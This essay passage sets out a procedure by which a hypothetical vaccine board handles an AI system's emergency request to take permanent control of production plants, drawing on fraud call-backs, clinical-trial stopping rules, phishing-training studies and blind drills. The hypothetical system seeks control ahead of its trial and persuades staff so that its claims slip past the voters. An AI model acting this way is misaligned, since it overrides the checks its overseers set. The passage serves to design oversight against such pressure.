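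A voluntary delay is easy to end. The people who chose it can shorten it if a competitor pulls ahead, and a delay measured in weeks can run out even if the work hasn't succeeded. An evidence rule would instead require a specific result before training starts, such as an outside team trying and failing to steal the weights.

Amodei now wants legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised to do alone in 2023, except that the law would also bind its American rivals and Anthropic couldn't rewrite it. Developers could still argue for an exception by pointing to China, and Amodei himself insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

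## Answering a request for a waiver, step by step

Anthropic took about a year to rewrite its policy, but the vaccine board has ten days, so it can't work out a procedure after the system's request arrives. Suppose the board has already adopted the emergency clause described earlier, which lets the system run two plants under supervision for thirty days once two foreign health agencies each confirm at least 500 cases in a week.

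### Day one: record the request and classify it

A clerk records the request in the system's own words, along with its deadline and the rule it affects. The system calls its proposal an "accelerated transition", in which it would take permanent control on day ten, the same day the trial starts. Staff then classify the request. This one defers the evidence until after an irreversible step, so it is a waiver and needs six votes. It would be a mistake to list it as a change of timetable, which four members could approve.

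The clerk also asks the system what the board should expect by day five if the outbreak is milder than the system claims. The answer is more useful if the system gives it before the figures are in.

That afternoon, staff compare the request with the emergency clause. The clause could cover emergency production but not a permanent transfer, so they split the request in two. The permanent transfer falls under the ordinary rule, which requires the trial first. If the board voted on both parts together, a member who wanted vaccine by day ten would also have to vote for the permanent transfer.

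### Days one to three: check the emergency independently

Companies face a similar problem when an email that seems to come from a supplier or their own chief executive tells them to send money to a new account immediately. Victims reported losing $3 billion to this kind of fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The standard defence is to phone the supposed sender to check. An FBI notice reposted as *FBI updates PSA on business email scam* (2015) tells staff to use a phone number they already had, never the one in the email. The bureau's page *Business Email Compromise* advises particular caution when the sender presses for quick action, and Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* lists requests for confidentiality as another warning sign.

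This advice comes without figures on how many frauds a phone call prevents. Its appeal is that the employee doesn't have to recognise a forgery, because she calls even when the email looks perfect.

The vaccine board can do the same by drawing up its own list of contacts at hospitals and health agencies before anyone applies. Staff ask the two agencies how many cases they confirmed last week, without passing on the system's argument. It would be a mistake to use the spreadsheet or the list of epidemiologists that the system attached to its request.

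International vaccine stockpiles already work at about the speed of a three-day outside check. When a country asks for emergency doses, the World Health Organization (WHO) circulates the request to four agencies within a day. They decide within two working days of having all the information they need, and UNICEF organises delivery within seven days of approval, which makes about ten days in total. However, these agencies release vaccine that already exists, and the total excludes time spent waiting for missing information.

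Suppose that on day three one agency reports 640 cases and the other 430. The clause requires 500 from each, so it doesn't apply yet, though somebody will point out that the average is 535. The board should ask the second agency whether any hospitals have yet to report. On day four that agency adds a late batch of records and confirms 610 cases, so the clause now applies.

### Days four to nine: buy time and use it

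The board now lets the system start production at the two plants, with engineers on every shift who can take back control of the production lines. Production is reversible because the plants can destroy a bad batch, but an injection can't be undone, so every batch stays in a locked warehouse until an outside laboratory has tested it. The likely mistake is to expand a limited step, for example by adding a third plant on day six because the first two are doing well.

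The board should also use these days to learn about the system. The board can rank possible tests by how soon they would finish and whether the result could change a vote. For example, an outside engineer could send a mislabelled ingredient down a line and see whether the system stops production. That takes a few hours, and the board would learn a lot if the system failed.

A count of good batches is weaker evidence than it seems. If the plants make twenty batches by day nine and all of them pass, the board can rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so a system that spoils one batch in ten could have produced the same record.

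The board could easily spend the whole period on the outbreak instead, since new case numbers arrive every morning. It could end up with an excellent file on the epidemic and almost nothing on whether the system should run the country's plants.

### How clinical trials handle early results

By day nine the results may look good enough that the system proposes to skip the rest of the trial. Drug trials face this pressure whenever a treatment seems to be working halfway through. Many have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who examine the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, recommends that members agree to a written charter, including the criteria for stopping early, before anyone analyses interim results.

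An invented trial shows why the criteria have to be strict. Half the patients get a new drug and half get a placebo, and the committee looks at the results after every 80 deaths, up to 400. If the committee stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance, 49 deaths against 31 would be enough at the first look. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, but over five looks the trial would still have about a 14 percent chance of stopping with a significant result that makes the drug look helpful or harmful.

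The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a stricter boundary in 1979. For this trial, it amounts to a gap of 42 deaths between the groups, whenever the committee looks:

| Deaths so far | Split that passes an ordinary 5% test | Split needed to stop under the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 49 to 31 | 61 to 19 |
| 160 | 93 to 67 | 101 to 59 |
| 240 | 136 to 104 | 141 to 99 |
| 320 | 178 to 142 | 181 to 139 |
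| 400 | 220 to 180 | 221 to 179 |

The boundary keeps the chance of a false result across all five looks at about 5 percent. Stopping the trial at the start requires an overwhelming difference, but by the end the boundary requires only one more death on one side than the ordinary test does.

FDA adds that committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The vaccine board could copy both ideas with a rule that lets the trial end on day 45 if the results pass a very high threshold set in advance, or at any time on much weaker signs of danger. But it can't wait until day nine to set the threshold. FDA's draft says committee members should have no role in redesigning a trial once they have seen how the treatment groups compare, because the results could influence the new design.

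### Day ten: decide and review

On day ten, the members vote on whether the applicant has completed the ninety-day trial and passed both outside tests. The board wrote that question when it adopted the rule. The applicant hasn't, so it doesn't get permanent control. The two supervised plants keep running until their thirty days are up.

The mistake here is to vote on a different question, as the nuclear regulators did at Davis-Besse when they asked whether an accident was likely. After a week of good batches, it will seem natural to ask, "Does anybody still think this system is dangerous?"

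Consumer law gives buyers time to reconsider once the seller is no longer talking to them. An American who buys something from a door-to-door seller can usually cancel within three business days, and the European Union allows 14 days for most online purchases. The board could similarly make a vote to waive or amend the rule take effect only after 14 days. During that time, the system could not contact anyone involved, and any two members could force a second vote. Supervised production does not need this delay because the engineers can stop it.

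The later review will be more useful if members write down on day ten how likely they consider each of the system's main predictions. Otherwise they may wrongly remember having expected whatever happened.

### Who hears the system and who votes

Throughout the ten days, the seven board members don't talk to the system. Three staff members, who have no vote, hear its case and turn its claims into questions for outsiders. The board members see only the outsiders' answers. The board uses staff for this because a waiver needs six votes, and if two board members gave up their votes to do it, only five would remain.

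Clinical trials separate roles too. The monitoring committee compares the treatment groups in a closed session, joined only by the statistician who prepared the analysis. The company can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment. If the committee recommends a change, FDA advises it to give the company only the data needed to decide. Trials use these barriers to keep results from the interested party, whereas the vaccine board would use them to keep that party's arguments from the voters.

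A summary can still pass the system's persuasion on to the board. Once the system has convinced the three staff members, they may sincerely describe a shaky forecast as "robust", or leave out a doubt that no longer seems important. Suppose the system convinces them in 80 percent of unwarranted cases, and a convinced team misleads the board half the time. Then 40 percent of unwarranted requests get through, far above the earlier limit of about 4.3 percent. Staying within that limit would require a convinced team to mislead the board no more than about one time in nineteen.

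The board can get closer to this by giving the staff as little as possible to summarise. Members could receive a form with specific entries, such as last week's confirmed cases, each filled in and signed by the agency that supplied it. The form would have no space for an overall assessment. A second outsider would check the most important entries without seeing the first outsider's answer. Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory, introduced a similar check for firearms evidence, in which the second analyst doesn't know what the first found.

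Some persuasion will probably still get through. The system can influence which questions the staff send out, so the board should write most of them in advance, and someone who has never talked to the system should add a few more. The staff also need a way to pass on a warning that doesn't fit the form, once an outsider has confirmed it.

Finding suitable outsiders is also difficult. The FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with companies in their field. A vaccine expert who once advised the manufacturer may still be a better checker than someone unfamiliar with the subject, as long as the board knows about the connection.

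### Can people learn to resist instead?

These steps are cumbersome, and a board might prefer to train its members to recognise manipulation. The largest body of evidence on such training comes from phishing, where criminals use emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

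*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months, the hospital sent them ten different fake phishing emails. It randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently people had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

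The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A fake password reset drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while a message about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. About 10 percent of staff clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. Someone who resists six attempts may therefore still fall for the seventh, which should worry a board if a system can keep rephrasing its request.

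Part of the problem was that people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other large trials are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that 801 employees in the group with voluntary training clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found some benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues report that emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis studied 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting, although their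 untrained group was small.

Rozema and Davis also give an example of an early result that didn't last. According to their poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), which covered about 4,000 people and apparently came from the same project, interactive training increased reporting by 37 percent. A firm that acted on the poster would have bought training for everybody.

Ho and colleagues think employers would do better to spend the money on technical protection. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website protects even an employee who has been fooled. The call-back rule does too. But none of these trials compared training directly with a change of procedure, so the case for changing procedure rests partly on the small effects of training.

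Unlike a nurse clearing her inbox between patients, board members would also have hours to prepare and would know who was trying to persuade them. Training might therefore help them more than it helped hospital staff. But training would still be a poor replacement for role separation, which works even when training fails.

### Signs that the rule is failing

A board can follow every step and still gradually come to grant too many requests. The share it grants is the simplest thing to track. In the earlier example, where three in ten requests were warranted, a board relying on a good outside test would grant about 28 percent, whereas one that the superior persuader could persuade would grant 83 percent. Suppose a board has granted five of its first eight requests. If it were deciding as well as the outside test, it would grant five or more by chance only about one time in twenty.

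If a board grants more than three in ten waiver requests, that is a reason to investigate but not proof of a problem, because that many requests may have been warranted. A very low share can also mislead. If staff record generous readings of the rule as "clarifications", the board may appear to grant no waivers.

The board can spot recurring "one-off" exceptions more easily if the log includes the reason for each. When the same reason appears a third time, the board should stop granting exceptions for it and decide openly whether to amend the rule for later applicants.

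The log should also show how many days passed between each change to a standard and the next decision that depended on it. Anthropic, for instance, narrowed a security standard eight days before putting it into effect. A short gap can have an innocent explanation, since people often notice a flaw in a rule when they are about to use it. But if most changes come just before a deadline and nearly all make the rule easier to satisfy, applicants' needs are probably driving the changes.

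The board should name someone to check each promised safeguard and set a date for the check. For example, if it approved a waiver in exchange for "round-the-clock engineers", someone should visit a plant at three in the morning three months later. If nobody can say who last checked a safeguard, the board should assume that it doesn't exist and suspend whatever it approved in exchange.

### Drills with planted requests

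Real requests may be too rare to show how well a board judges them, and nobody knows for certain which were warranted. Drills avoid both problems. An outside examiner plants test requests among the real ones, knowing which test requests are warranted, and counts the board's mistakes on them.

Houston's laboratory does this with forensic evidence. Analysts at other crime laboratories usually know when they are being tested, as Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) pointed out, but its own analysts don't. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the laboratory planted 317 blood samples between September 2015 and July 2018. It found no alcohol in any of the 89 samples that contained none, which shows with 95 percent confidence that its false positive rate on such samples was below about 3.3 percent.

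The same calculation tells the vaccine board how many unwarranted requests it needs to plant. If its true rate of false waivers were 4.3 percent, it would correctly refuse any one of them 95.7 percent of the time. It would refuse 69 in a row only 4.8 percent of the time, so 69 correct refusals would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower. If the board makes a mistake, it needs a longer series:

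| False waivers allowed | Unwarranted requests needed | Chance that a board with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 25% |
| 1 | 109 | 36% |
| 2 | 145 | 44% |

The last column shows that even a board with a 2 percent error rate would fail the 69-request drill three times out of four. To give that board about an 82 percent chance of passing, the examiner would need roughly 400 requests and could allow up to ten mistakes.

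Finding a bad board takes much less work. If a board grants 80 percent of unwarranted requests, it would almost certainly grant at least one of the first three. If it grants 10 percent, ten requests would reveal a mistake about two times out of three. So a board could start with ten, fix any problems they reveal and attempt the longer series later.

The examiner has to plant warranted requests too, or a board that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Adding 30 warranted requests to the 69 would keep the proportion at about three in ten. If the board granted 27 of those 30, its true rate of granting warranted requests would probably be between 73 and 98 percent.

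These figures apply only to requests like the ones in the drill. The hospital staff in the phishing trial would have stayed well under a 4.3 percent limit with the password reset message but far exceeded it with the vacation policy message. The examiner should therefore use the most persuasive AI available and vary the arguments, because 69 versions of one story are little more than a single test.

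The board also has to keep drills from doing harm. Members who suspect that every alarming request is a test might ignore a real outbreak, so they should treat each request as real, and the examiner should stop any approval of a test request before it reaches the plants. Drills are easier to run when voting members and staff have separate roles, because the examiner can test the members with a realistic form and separately test the staff in live conversations with a persuader, without staging a fake epidemic.

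After a false waiver, the examiner should show the members which entry on the form they could have checked and whom they should have called, because feedback can affect whether people repeat a mistake. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 phishing drills. Clicking in one drill made a person an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click in the next, possibly because nothing bad had happened. The effect largely disappeared when the training page explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails.
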